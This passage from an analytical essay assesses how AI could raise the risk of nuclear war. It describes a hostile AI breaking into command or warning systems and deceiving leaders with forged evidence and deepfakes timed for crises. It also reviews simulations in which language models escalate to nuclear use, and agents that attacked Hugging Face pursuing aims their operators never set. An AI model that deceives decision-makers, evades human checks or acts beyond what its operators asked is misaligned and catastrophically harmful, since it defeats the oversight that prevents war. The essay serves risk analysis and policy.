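Nuclear command systems may also become less isolated. The United States is replacing much of its nuclear command equipment, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that some proposals would use commercial systems, the kind of product that Irregular let Astra attack. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a Pentagon strategy to link sensors and commanders across all the armed forces, with AI sorting the incoming data. One of the strategy's five lines of work is to bring nuclear command, control and communications into this wider system. An AI that broke into a system supplying warning data could use it to deceive the people who give launch orders, even if that system didn't carry the orders themselves.

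For now, a direct launch looks like one of the least likely ways for a hostile AI to start a nuclear war, at least in the United States. The AI would have to cross an air gap, obtain codes and get several vetted people to act, and nothing in the 2026 evidence comes close to showing that an AI could do all three. This estimate is much less certain for states that reveal little about their safeguards and for equipment still being designed.

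Defenders could use the same AI skills. They own the equipment, know how it works and can have an AI search it for flaws before an intruder does. The Federation lists this among the less risky uses. Williams wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out regular, independent reviews of its protection against accidental, inadvertent and unauthorised use. She warns that older reviews may have assumed that systems behave largely as their designers intended and that engineers can test them adequately, but neither assumption is safe once a system includes AI.

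## Could a hostile AI get people to launch them?

The codes, locks and two-person rules around nuclear weapons exist to stop people who have no authority to fire them, but they don't stop a president who orders a launch because he believes something false. If a hostile AI deceived him into giving that order, officers would confirm that it came from him, and crews would carry it out as trained. The AI would not have to cross an air gap or steal a code. Officers may refuse an illegal order, but an order to retaliate against an apparent attack would not look illegal, and the officers might have seen the same false evidence as the president.

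### Fake attacks, forged evidence and provoked wars

An AI would have to break into the warning system to make it show missiles that don't exist. Changing what people believe about a real event would be easier. *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Dumbacher, 2025) describes how American officials would try to verify a warning. Besides secret sources, they might look at recent statements by foreign leaders and check social media and foreign news for accounts from the ground. An AI could plant false material in those public sources without access to any military network.

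Dumbacher worries about deepfakes, which are realistic video, images or audio that somebody has altered or invented. She suggests that one might cause an American leader to mistake a Russian missile test for the start of an attack, or a Chinese live-fire exercise for an attack on America's allies. Satellites and radars would still track the missile test accurately, and only its purpose would be in doubt.

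An AI could also forge evidence of an attack that hasn't started. During a crisis, a fake recording of enemy commanders discussing a surprise strike might convince a government that it had to fire first. The government couldn't use radar to disprove the recording, because the supposed attack would not have begun.

A slower method would be to push two governments into a real conflict. An AI might spend months feeding each side evidence of the other's bad faith, or arrange incidents that each would blame on the other. A leader who used a nuclear weapon in the resulting war could understand the fighting correctly but not know who had provoked it. That would be deliberate use, unlike a launch in response to a fake attack, which would be inadvertent.

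Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher and former member of the board that sets the Doomsday Clock, has described three hypothetical scenarios in which AI contributes to nuclear escalation. They involve Taiwan, a confrontation between the United States and North Korea, and a NATO exercise that triggers a crisis in Europe (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). Lin argues that synthetic content influences early assessments and crisis briefings, "often with more impact than traditional intelligence" (Genetic Literacy Project, *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment*, 2026). If this were generally true, governments would already be in serious trouble, but recent conflicts offer some evidence that it isn't.

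### Choosing the moment

Cold War false alarms came at random. Most of the well-documented ones happened outside an acute crisis, some showed attacks that no enemy would plan, and each time somebody found a second source that contradicted the alarm. A deceiver could wait for a crisis, invent a plausible attack and forge a second source to confirm it.

This can make a large difference even if people are no more gullible than before. In the earlier invented example, a false alarm must get past three people, each with a 5% chance of believing it in quiet times and a 30% chance in a crisis. Suppose that, during a crisis, evidence that agrees with the alarm would raise each person's chance to 60%.

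| Kind of false alarm | Chance that each person believes it | Chance that all three do |
|---|---|---|
| Random, in quiet times | 5% | 1 in 8,000 |
| Random, with one alarm in twenty during a crisis | 5% or 30% | 1 in 680 |
| Timed for a crisis | 30% | 1 in 37 |
| Timed for a crisis, with agreeing evidence | 60% | About 1 in 5 |

In this example, good timing makes a fake about 18 times as dangerous as an average random alarm, and evidence that agrees with it multiplies the danger by another eight. The true figures could be much lower or higher. The calculation also treats the three people's judgments as independent, but people who look at the same forged material tend to be wrong together.

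A deceiver could also try again. With a 1-in-37 chance each time, ten attempts would give about a 24% chance of at least one success if nobody learned from the failures. But after a few exposed fakes, officials would be slower to believe the next alarm, which would also protect them against ordinary false alarms. They might also become slower to believe a true reassurance.

Something like that happened to the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in March 2026. *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (Chowdhury, 2026) recounts how people saw six fingers on his hand in a blurry frame from a genuine video and concluded that the video was AI-generated and that he was dead. Fact-checkers showed that the extra finger was the bulge of his palm, but the chatbot Grok still told users that the footage was fake, and people made the same accusation about his team's further attempts to prove he was alive. A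 foreign government would have better ways than asking a chatbot to find out whether Netanyahu was alive. But a leader who went on television in a crisis to deny ordering an attack might have trouble convincing the other country's public, which could press its government to respond.

### Fakes in real conflicts

A few weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a deepfake showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their weapons. The following year, another led people to believe that Vladimir Putin had interrupted state television to declare a full mobilisation. *Deepfakes, nuclear weapons*, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes an attempt to reach officials directly, in which somebody imitated US Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice to get his counterparts to share information.

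India and Pakistan fought in May 2025 amid what the Lowy Institute calls "a fog of AI-generated half-truths". Singer writes in AI Frontiers that fakes have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers. He cites American and Pakistani leaders who have reacted to AI-generated images and spread them online. This shows that fakes reach people with authority over nuclear weapons, but not that any of those people made a military decision because of one.

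During the 2026 war with Iran, the New York Times counted more than 110 different AI-generated posts in two weeks, with millions of views, according to *AI War Fakes Create Chaos On Social Media During Israel-Iran Conflict* (Kanchwala, 2026). Some fake footage showed the American aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln on fire. An Iranian military spokesman had also claimed that Iran had "neutralized" the ship, so two apparent sources agreed. President Trump said he then called a general to ask why the ship seemed to be burning down, and the general told him that nobody had fired a bullet at it (Anews, *Trump claims videos of burning USS ship, Middle East buildings are AI-generated*, 2026).

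If Trump's account is accurate, the fake reached a president with nuclear weapons, and he took it seriously enough to ask about it. It then failed at once because he could reach somebody who knew the truth. That counts against Lin's claim about the relative influence of fakes and intelligence. But the US Navy can easily find out whether one of its own ships is on fire. If the fake had shown Iran or Russia preparing a weapon, no American general could have ruled it out so easily.

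Exposing a fake doesn't stop it from circulating. In September, people presented a video that had been online since at least March as footage of a new attack (Lead Stories, *FAKE Video Shows American Carrier On Fire After Iranian Missile Attack*, 2026).

Leaders can also spread fakes knowingly. The left-leaning site Raw Story reported in *Impeachment calls as Trump froths at AI video of Kharg Island* (2026) that in August 2026 Trump posted an AI-generated video of Kharg Island, Iran's main oil hub, being destroyed. Anyone in Iran who checked the account would have found that it was the American president's, so verifying who published a video is a poor test of whether the event took place.

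There is no public evidence that any of these fakes caused a military attack. But many people could examine them, and their makers mostly seem to have made them for attention or propaganda. A fake that a hostile AI made for a few officials and showed only to them would face much less scrutiny.

### War planners and a fake news report

No published experiment appears to test whether forged evidence changes real officials' decisions about nuclear weapons. In the King's College London simulation that Singer criticises, language models played the leaders, so it provides little evidence of how easily people could be deceived.

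Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military's deepfake weakness* describes a NATO exercise in late 2025 in which experienced war planners received accurate situation reports mixed with false AI analysis and deepfakes. The planners "repeatedly ignored accurate reporting in favor of a single fabricated video" and ordered military action in a fictional region because of it.

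This is worrying because the planners had true information in front of them and did not use it. But the account comes from Reality Defender, which made the deepfakes for the exercise and sells software for detecting them. Judging the video's effect would require knowing how many planners took part and what a similar group decided without seeing it. The planners were also making a non-nuclear decision about a fictional place, where a mistake would kill nobody. People who believed they might start a nuclear war would probably check more carefully, though they might also have less time.

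### How persuasive is AI?

There is much better data on whether AI can talk people into something than on whether it can deceive them with forged evidence. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and two other universities, registered their plans in advance.

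In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages, typically for about 14 minutes, with an AI or a human trying to persuade them, and rated the position again. The researchers didn't tell them which it was. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders shifted people's ratings, compared with a chat about a non-political subject, and how much further the AI shifted them.

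| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, prepared for weeks and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Among people who opposed the position at the start, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity, and the AI increased donations by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

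The AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People could also barely tell when their partner was giving them false information. The correlation between the share of inaccurate claims and the feeling that the partner had lied was 0.05.

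### From a survey panel to a president

Persuading a president to order a nuclear strike would be much harder than shifting a volunteer's opinion on British policy by 13 points. In the experiments nobody argued the other side, whereas a president in a crisis would hear from several advisers, most of whom he would know. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that their AI, which was more persuasive than strangers, may not be more persuasive than people an audience already trusts. They also tested only text conversations with volunteers, in which little was at stake.

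The AI might lose its main advantage on the president's conference call. Officers and advisers would be speaking to him, so nobody could deliver hundreds of words in a second, and at human speed the AI was no better than a good debater. It would also have to get on the call first, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that a persuasive AI still needs access to the people it wants to persuade.

The findings are more relevant to people further from the decision to launch. Analysts, legislators, journalists and voters read a lot of text, and many of them already talk to chatbots. An AI that made thousands of them somewhat more hostile to another country could help cause a crisis without reaching a head of state. But the effect might not last. When the researchers contacted people again after five to ten months, the AI's average effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect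 on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. An AI could talk to the same person many times, but nobody knows whether repetition would make the effect last.

An AI that officials already used for advice would start with an advantage. In a set of slides, *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Lin (2025) asks what keeping a human "in the loop" means if the president gets all his information from screens that a language model controls. A hostile AI controlling those screens would have access to the president, his trust, and control over which other sources he saw. The experiments gave the AI none of these advantages, so they can't show how persuasive it would be.

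### Radars, phone calls and doubt

A fake video would not show up on early-warning satellites or radars. Lin argues in slides that AI could do little to improve attack warning because it is "constrained by physics," and the same constraint protects it from a deceiver outside the system. To fake an attack in full, an AI would have to tamper with both the satellites and the radars and make their false data match. Otherwise, it would have to convince a president to retaliate against missiles that no sensor had detected. However, Lin warns that nuclear command has never been completely isolated. For example, it can depend on commercial satellites, and its leaders get information from outside.

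Dumbacher argues that the United States should put accuracy ahead of speed, because it could still retaliate after an enemy weapon landed. A president who took this advice would be very unlikely to launch in response to an attack that wasn't real.

Sensors and patience help much less against forged evidence of an enemy's plans. A government that expects an attack tomorrow won't be reassured by an empty radar screen, and waiting may look like the dangerous choice. Lin doubts that AI will make governments much more confident in their assessments of an adversary's intentions, so a deceiver would be exploiting a real weakness. But nobody would face a ten-minute deadline, and if a president asked officers for a first strike, they would want to know why.

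A government can test such evidence by asking the other government. At the end of 2025, Dumbacher noted that Washington had a crisis hotline to Moscow but not to Beijing. Modern Diplomacy's *How AI-Powered Disinformation Could Ignite a Nuclear Crisis in South Asia* (2025) proposes that India and Pakistan share a tool for detecting deepfakes and build such checks into their military hotlines. A hotline may not settle the matter, since a government planning an attack would also deny it. It works better for questions the other side can answer with evidence, such as whether a missile launch was a test.

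Singer considers leaders' confidence in their own judgment a strong protection against handing decisions to machines, but it is a weaker protection against being deceived by them. A president who would never obey an AI might still believe a video without knowing an AI had made it. Dumbacher thinks policymakers may trust "what their own eyes and devices tell them" more than an intelligence assessment, and Singer notes that leaders under pressure tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. A more reliable protection is that almost nobody wants to start a nuclear war, so most leaders would look for reasons to doubt the evidence.

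A deceiver would usually have to fool other people besides the president. Warning teams, intelligence agencies, military commanders and allies all see different information, and any of them might notice a contradiction. This is the main weakness of a single forged video. An AI might do better than a human forger if it could prepare consistent material for many audiences at once, but the task would still get harder with each additional person who had independent knowledge.

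An AI would be worse off if investigators traced the fake back to it, because governments would then know they had a hostile AI to deal with. But governments might well blame someone else. Trump, for example, attributed the fake carrier footage to Iran. During a conflict, the obvious suspect is a rival government, and if each side blamed the other for a failed deception, both could still become more hostile.

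### What states and hoaxers can already do

In late November 2008, during the terrorist attacks on Mumbai, a hoaxer posing as India's foreign minister telephoned Asif Ali Zardari, the president of nuclear-armed Pakistan, and threatened war. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that Pakistan put its air force on high alert. Condoleezza Rice, then the American secretary of state, called the real minister, who denied making the threat.

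States can do more. *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat* (Drollette, 2026) summarises Polina Sinovets's account of Russia's campaign in October 2022, when Moscow falsely claimed that Ukraine was about to set off a "dirty bomb", a device that spreads radioactive material. Sinovets argues that Putin used deepfakes and other disinformation to justify in advance the possible use of a tactical nuclear weapon, and that he wanted to intimidate Ukraine and its allies while 20,000 to 30,000 Russian troops withdrew from Kherson.

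All of this is part of the existing risk, as is anything that people do with better tools. Byman, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfakes and International Conflict*, write that deceit has always been part of war, but that almost any party to a conflict can now produce realistic audio and video of an opponent's leaders. Lin writes in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation* that language models similarly require much less expertise than older methods. The sceptic can reasonably argue that as these tools spread, people will be able to carry out more of the deception that a hostile AI could, so the AI would add less to the risk.

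But most human deceivers don't want a nuclear war. Putin was trying to protect a retreat. A government that deceives a nuclear rival usually hopes to gain something and survive, so it has reason to stop before the rival fires. Some terrorists might welcome a war between two nuclear powers, but they have far fewer resources than a state. No human group is known to have had both that aim and the means to pursue it. A hostile AI that wanted such a war could have both, because it could forge evidence for many audiences, hold thousands of conversations and wait years for the right crisis.

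Many hostile AIs would not want a nuclear war, since it would destroy things they need. An AI that only wanted governments to distrust each other would add less to the risk than one that wanted war, because states already do a lot to create that distrust.

People might also rely on a hostile AI to check facts, which would give it a position few foreign governments could obtain. In the Netanyahu case, Grok helped spread a falsehood by mistake when people used it to check a video. A hostile chatbot with millions of users could make a forgery and then tell anyone who asked that it was genuine. This would work much better on the public than on an intelligence agency with its own sources, unless the agency's analysts had come to depend on the same model.

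Dumbacher suggests policymakers might require a president to consult congressional leaders before a nuclear first strike, or give intelligence professionals time to validate the information behind the decision. Either rule would make it harder for a hoaxer, a foreign government or a hostile AI to provoke one with forged evidence of an enemy's plans. Radars and satellites are least able to expose this kind of deception.

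## Does AI raise the risk more without hostile aims?

A government can come to believe something false even when nobody is trying to deceive it. In spring 2026, while the United States was at war with Iran, an American special operations analyst asked an AI chatbot about the available intelligence on a Chinese ship in the region. The chatbot's answer wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to write up the finding in the standard format for intelligence reports. A boarding party was getting ready and aircraft had taken off when an official checked the report more carefully and discovered the mistake.

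CNN reported the incident on 18 September, quoting a source who said the report "almost started a war". Some writers think it shows that malevolence is the wrong worry. Thorne, in *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust too much*, argues that a hostile superintelligence depends on a chain of large, unproven steps, while an AI that is wrong and trusted requires none of them. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complains that the tech world is so busy with imaginary doomsdays that it ignores a real one. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, thinks the incident shows the limits of relying on a human in the loop.

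The incident supports Keating well, since several humans were in the loop and most acted on the false report. It is weaker evidence about nuclear war, because China would have had to answer the boarding with force, and the two governments would then have had to keep escalating until one used a nuclear weapon. Thorne's chain of unproven steps has also become shorter, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were already pursuing something their operators had not asked for.

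### Blind spots and overload

Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI could trigger a nuclear war by amplifying blind spots in human thinking, speeding up spirals of escalation and overwhelming leaders with information during a crisis. Paul Slovic is a psychologist who studies how people judge risk.

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports some of these blind spots in survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans. Several habits of mind increased support for nuclear strikes. One was psychic numbing, the tendency to feel less about each death as the death toll grows. Another was comparison, which can make a terrible option look acceptable beside a worse one. Even people who opposed nuclear weapons became more willing to accept their use as projected American troop deaths rose.

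Leaders have their own biases, and *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* names four: overconfidence, the planning fallacy (underestimating how long a plan will take and what it will cost), the illusion of validity (trusting a judgment because the story behind it is coherent), and the prominence effect (deciding by the consideration that is easiest to defend). It argues that many leaders of newer nuclear powers are freer to act on such biases because institutions and public opinion constrain them less.

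An AI adviser could make this worse. It might show a president two options side by side, an invasion with 20,000 expected American deaths and a "limited" nuclear strike with almost none. That kind of comparison moved people in the surveys, and the AI could produce it in seconds, in confident prose, without anyone asking what it left out. But a human planner could write the same comparison, and the surveys show that the bias exists but don't measure how much AI would add to it. *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a conference paper, argues that AI advice may systematically push leaders toward aggression, partly by speeding up decisions to use force. A fair test would give experienced officers the same crisis with and without an AI adviser and compare their choices.

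### Arms racing, miscalculation and speed

Singer doubts that any leader would let AI decide on a launch, but he thinks AI is already making people more likely to start a nuclear war. He describes three mechanisms in an essay in AI Frontiers.

The first way AI could raise the risk without hostile aims is by driving an arms race. A country could fall well behind in older weapons and still deter its rivals, as China has done with about 16% as many warheads as the United States. But leaders seem to fear that a small lead in AI might be decisive, that a country which falls behind might never catch up, and that nobody yet knows which kind of AI will matter most. So each side spends more and feels less safe. Singer's evidence for this is mostly how governments talk, such as the American description of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 as a "Sputnik moment". An arms race also needs a further cause to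 become a war, and the Cold War nuclear arms race never had one.

His second mechanism is miscalculation. A country can count a rival's ships and missiles, but it can learn little from the rival's data centres about what its AI can do in battle. Singer recalls the "bomber gap" and the "missile gap", imaginary Soviet leads that frightened Americans in the 1950s and, he argues, contributed to the Cuban missile crisis. He also expects leaders to misunderstand their own new weapons. Before the First World War, many believed that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured whoever attacked first, but they actually favoured defence. People now make similar claims about AI. And since no country will reveal its best systems in advance, opposing military AIs may first be used against each other in a real conflict, where nobody will know how they interact.

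The third mechanism is speed, which Singer attributes to new weapons, not to instant decisions by machines. Hypersonic glide vehicles, such as Russia's Avangard, steer around sensors and defences. He says they can cut the time for a decision to under 10 minutes, from the traditional 15 to 30.

Satellites would still detect the heat of the rocket that launches a glide vehicle, so the first warning would come about as early as before. But the vehicle flies lower than an ordinary warhead, so ground radar would detect it later, leaving less time before impact. This loss is serious because the Cold War false alarms ended when somebody checked a second source, which was often radar.

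### Twenty-one simulated crises

The most widely reported evidence about AI's own inclinations comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

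On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action. The signal didn't have to match the action, so the models could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level at least once. Tactical weapons here are nuclear weapons for use against military targets in the disputed territory.

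| Model | Nuclear signals or alerts | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The best-known figure from Payne's study, 95%, means different things in different accounts. In the paper, it is the share of games in which both sides sent nuclear signals, whether or not they used a weapon. Jacobs, in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, gives it as the share in which at least one side used tactical weapons. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* uses it first for nuclear strikes and then, a few lines later, for signals.

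Jacobs's version could also be true. The rates in the table imply that 32 of the 42 players used a tactical weapon at some point, so the share of games in which at least one player did so could be anywhere from 76% to 100%. But Singer confuses the share of games with the share of decisions in saying that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time". The average game lasted about 16 turns, and a player with a 5% chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would use one in more than half of games that long.

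The study's rule on accidents has also drawn criticism. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more severe. Only the player who had the accident knew about it. Payne sensibly wanted to test how the models would handle a misunderstanding, but the accidents could only make an action more severe, and the results include them.

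This matters most at the top of the scale. Three players reached all-out nuclear war, two of them by accident. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the rule raised both to all-out war. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. Payne reports this clearly, yet also writes that GPT "proved willing to reach 1000", the score for all-out war, and contrasts it with Claude. Some of that contrast may be due to luck. Jacobs makes a different mistake, describing the accidents as choices that went further than the models' reasoning supported.

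The games also rewarded aggression. Each had a winner, most ended when one side knocked the other out, and the models had nothing to lose except the game. People didn't play the same games for comparison, so the study can't support headlines about AI being more bloodthirsty than humans. In an earlier war game between the United States and China, researchers found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts, but that game had no nuclear options.

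These objections weaken two of Payne's other findings less than they weaken the 95% figure. First, the models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing. Second, GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in all of its games with a deadline. The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so time pressure may not fully explain the difference. Still, anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises would have concluded that it was cautious.

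### One question, asked five times

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used a simpler method on a much larger scale. The researchers, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, half of them about escalation in a crisis. They put different real countries in the role of the decision-maker and sometimes added a sentence or two to raise the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight American and Chinese models answered each prompt five times, with the options in a new random order each time, for a total of about 380,000 responses.

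In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. The share of nuclear answers ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini recommended using a nuclear weapon most often, in 1.9% of its answers. It was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

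GPT-5.2, which was tested in both studies, used tactical weapons in 64% of Payne's games but recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its benchmark answers. The set-up probably explains much of the difference. A benchmark question ends after one answer, whereas a game offers a new chance to escalate on every turn, against an opponent who is escalating too. A real crisis is more like the game in this respect, but real leaders often make concessions.

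The benchmark's more useful result is that the answers were unstable. The models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models gave nuclear answers most often when advising North Korea, and the extra sentences raised the rate for three models. Jensen and colleagues also mention a study in which some models recommended nuclear strikes much less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. Differences between countries may be reasonable, since North Korea has fewer conventional options than the United States, but different answers to the same question are harder to defend.

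Neither study measures the chance that a government will use a nuclear weapon. Jacobs quotes Tong Zhao, a researcher at Princeton, who agrees with Payne that no country is likely to hand its arsenal to a machine soon, but expects planners to have stronger reasons to rely on AI when time is very short. The studies show that a model's advice can change from one run to the next. An officer who asked once would get a confident recommendation with no hint of this, and one who asked several times could keep the answer he preferred. The studies can't show whether a president would follow the advice, because the games were played between machines. Both studies also used older models than the ones governments could use today.

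### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

AI might weaken deterrence even if it killed no one and no one asked its advice. Geist and Lohn's 2018 study for RAND did much to spread this idea. A World Economic Forum article (2018) illustrates it with a hypothetical system that combines drone footage, satellite data and even social media posts into a complete picture of an opponent's weapons. A country facing such a system might conclude that a surprise attack could destroy its ability to retaliate. It would then look for a way to restore the balance, even if doing so was dangerous.

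The fear could do harm even if the system didn't work. A government that doubted its missiles would survive an attack might put them on higher alert, plan to launch on warning or let local commanders fire without orders. Any of these would make a false alarm more dangerous.

Mobile land-based missiles are much easier to find than submarines. Their launchers drive on roads that satellites can photograph, and AI can search the photographs much faster than people can. The owner can still make launchers harder to find by using tunnels, decoys and bad weather, or by moving them after a satellite has passed. Light and radio waves travel only short distances through seawater, so navies mostly listen for submarines. AI may be able to detect a faint engine in a noisy ocean, but only if the sound reaches a microphone.

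An attacker would also have to find nearly all of a country's missile submarines at once. Suppose a country has eight at sea and AI gives its enemy a 90% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. That figure is invented, and far higher than anyone is known to have achieved. The enemy would still have only a 43% chance of finding all eight, and a single surviving American submarine can carry about 90 warheads. Britain would have much more reason to worry, because it normally keeps only one missile submarine on patrol and its enemy would need to find only that one.

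A real loss of second-strike capability looks unlikely soon for the United States and more plausible for countries with small nuclear forces. Goldstein and Salib also doubt that AI could neutralise nuclear arsenals. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2024 survey fits this view, since the median respondent did not raise their forecast of a nuclear catastrophe when asked to assume that submarines had become easier to detect. The survey result is only mildly reassuring, because respondents were judging a situation nobody has experienced.

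AI in conventional weapons might also put pressure on weak countries. Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war* considers whether an incident involving autonomous conventional weapons might escalate, and whether such weapons might leave some countries so much weaker on the battlefield that they would be more tempted to use nuclear weapons. It treats the size of each danger as an open question and lists what researchers would need to find out.

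### Automated threats

Nuclear threats often fail because they are hard to believe. If Russia invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack on any NATO country that defended it, carrying out the threat would invite nuclear retaliation against Russia. NATO's leaders might reasonably guess that Russia's president would not go through with it.

A machine that fired automatically could make a nuclear threat more believable, because a leader would no longer have to be willing to carry it out. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested this scenario on members of the British Parliament and the British public. Respondents found a Russian threat more credible and were more willing to back down when it was automated.

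This weakens Singer's argument that leaders will never hand over the decision because they don't like to share power. A leader might automate a threat to gain power over others, expecting that the machine would never have to fire. The Soviet Perimeter system was for retaliation after an attack, but Schwartz and Horowitz worry that states will be tempted to use automation for conquest.

People in the experiment accept that the machine exists, but a real government would have to convince its enemies that it had built one and could not switch it off in time. British politicians might also behave differently if an ally were actually under attack. But the finding is worrying even if the effect is small. Such a threat works best when the machine really would fire, and then any mistake about whether someone had crossed the line could start a war. An automated threat is meant to leave nobody in a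 position to catch such a mistake. People did catch one in June 1980, when a faulty chip put imaginary missiles on American screens, by comparing the screens and seeing that they disagreed.

### Wars over AI itself

Governments might also fight to stop a rival from building advanced AI. If leaders believe that the first country to build a superintelligence will permanently dominate the others, they have a reason to attack a rival's data centres before it builds one. The United States and China, the two leaders in AI, both have nuclear weapons, and they might fight over Taiwan and its chip factories anyway.

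*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes using this danger as a deterrent. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction. A state that made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first by covert hacking and, if that failed, perhaps by bombing data centres. Knowing this, no state would make the bid. They argue that something like this deterrence already exists, since large AI projects are easy to disrupt. To make it more stable, they suggest that governments spell out the steps of escalation in advance and build data centres far from cities.

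The comparison with nuclear deterrence fails because AI progress is harder to observe than a missile attack. Missiles in flight show up on satellites and radars, and everyone agrees on what they mean. Progress in AI happens inside computers, and experts disagree about how close anybody is to superintelligence. A government could attack a project that was nowhere near success, or overlook one that was close. It would also be under pressure to act early, before the rival dispersed or protected its computers. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear power's territory is an attack on its homeland, and that country would have to guess whether the bombing would stop there.

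In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to build AGI increases nuclear instability and makes safety research less likely to succeed. They prefer cooperation between governments, though they leave room for carefully designed deterrence. They also doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers, which matters a great deal for the risk of war. If the loser would still have submarines that nobody could find, losing would be bad but survivable, and starting a war to avoid it would make little sense. However, leaders who are frightened enough might not reason this way.

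Past restraint gives some grounds for hope. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964, when China could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons, but decided against it. Soviet leaders threatened China during the border fighting of 1969 but also held back. In a dispute over AI, both sides would already have nuclear weapons, which would make an attack more dangerous. However, governments would have more to fear from a rival gaining superintelligence, and even those used to living with nuclear-armed rivals might not believe they could live with that.

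### Better warning and more time

AI could also make nuclear war less likely. Geist and Lohn thought it might eventually reduce distrust between nuclear powers, if those powers first found a stable way to live with the new capabilities. A nervous government could use software that analyzes thousands of satellite images to check whether its rival's bombers were still parked and its missile crews were keeping their normal routine. This would help it avoid being fooled by forged evidence of a planned attack.

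AI may be most useful for explaining false alarms. In June 1980, a program comparing the screens at different command posts could have shown almost at once that they disagreed. In 1995, software might have matched the Norwegian rocket to the scientists' launch notice, which evidently never reached the radar crews.

AI would be much less useful for confirming an attack than for casting doubt on a reported one. Suppose a warning system checks for an attack once a minute and wrongly reports one only once in a million checks. A year has about 526,000 minutes, so the system would produce a false alarm roughly every two years. No country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack on another, so every such alarm so far would have been false. Even a very accurate system's reports of an attack would therefore nearly always be wrong, while its reports of no attack would nearly always be right.

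Another problem, identified in Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025), is that an AI learns mostly from data gathered in peacetime. In a crisis, forces move, communications fail and both sides do things they have never done before. An AI that has learned what is normal in peacetime might then report alarming patterns everywhere, just when leaders are most ready to believe it.

Whether AI gives leaders more time to decide depends on how governments use it. If software cuts the time needed to check a warning from four minutes to one, the president has three more minutes to think. But governments could also respond by planning for a faster launch, or by putting off moving missiles out of vulnerable silos. In 1979, Odom objected to the launch-on-warning option on the grounds that the warning systems weren't good enough. Better systems would answer that objection, which could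 make more countries willing to fire on a warning.

### Do the risks compete?

At present, AI without hostile aims probably does more to raise the risk of nuclear war than hostile AI does. It is already used inside military organisations, and the case of the Chinese ship shows that its mistakes can lead armed forces to act. A hostile AI is still only a possibility, though it could do more damage than ordinary AI errors, which are common and modest in effect.

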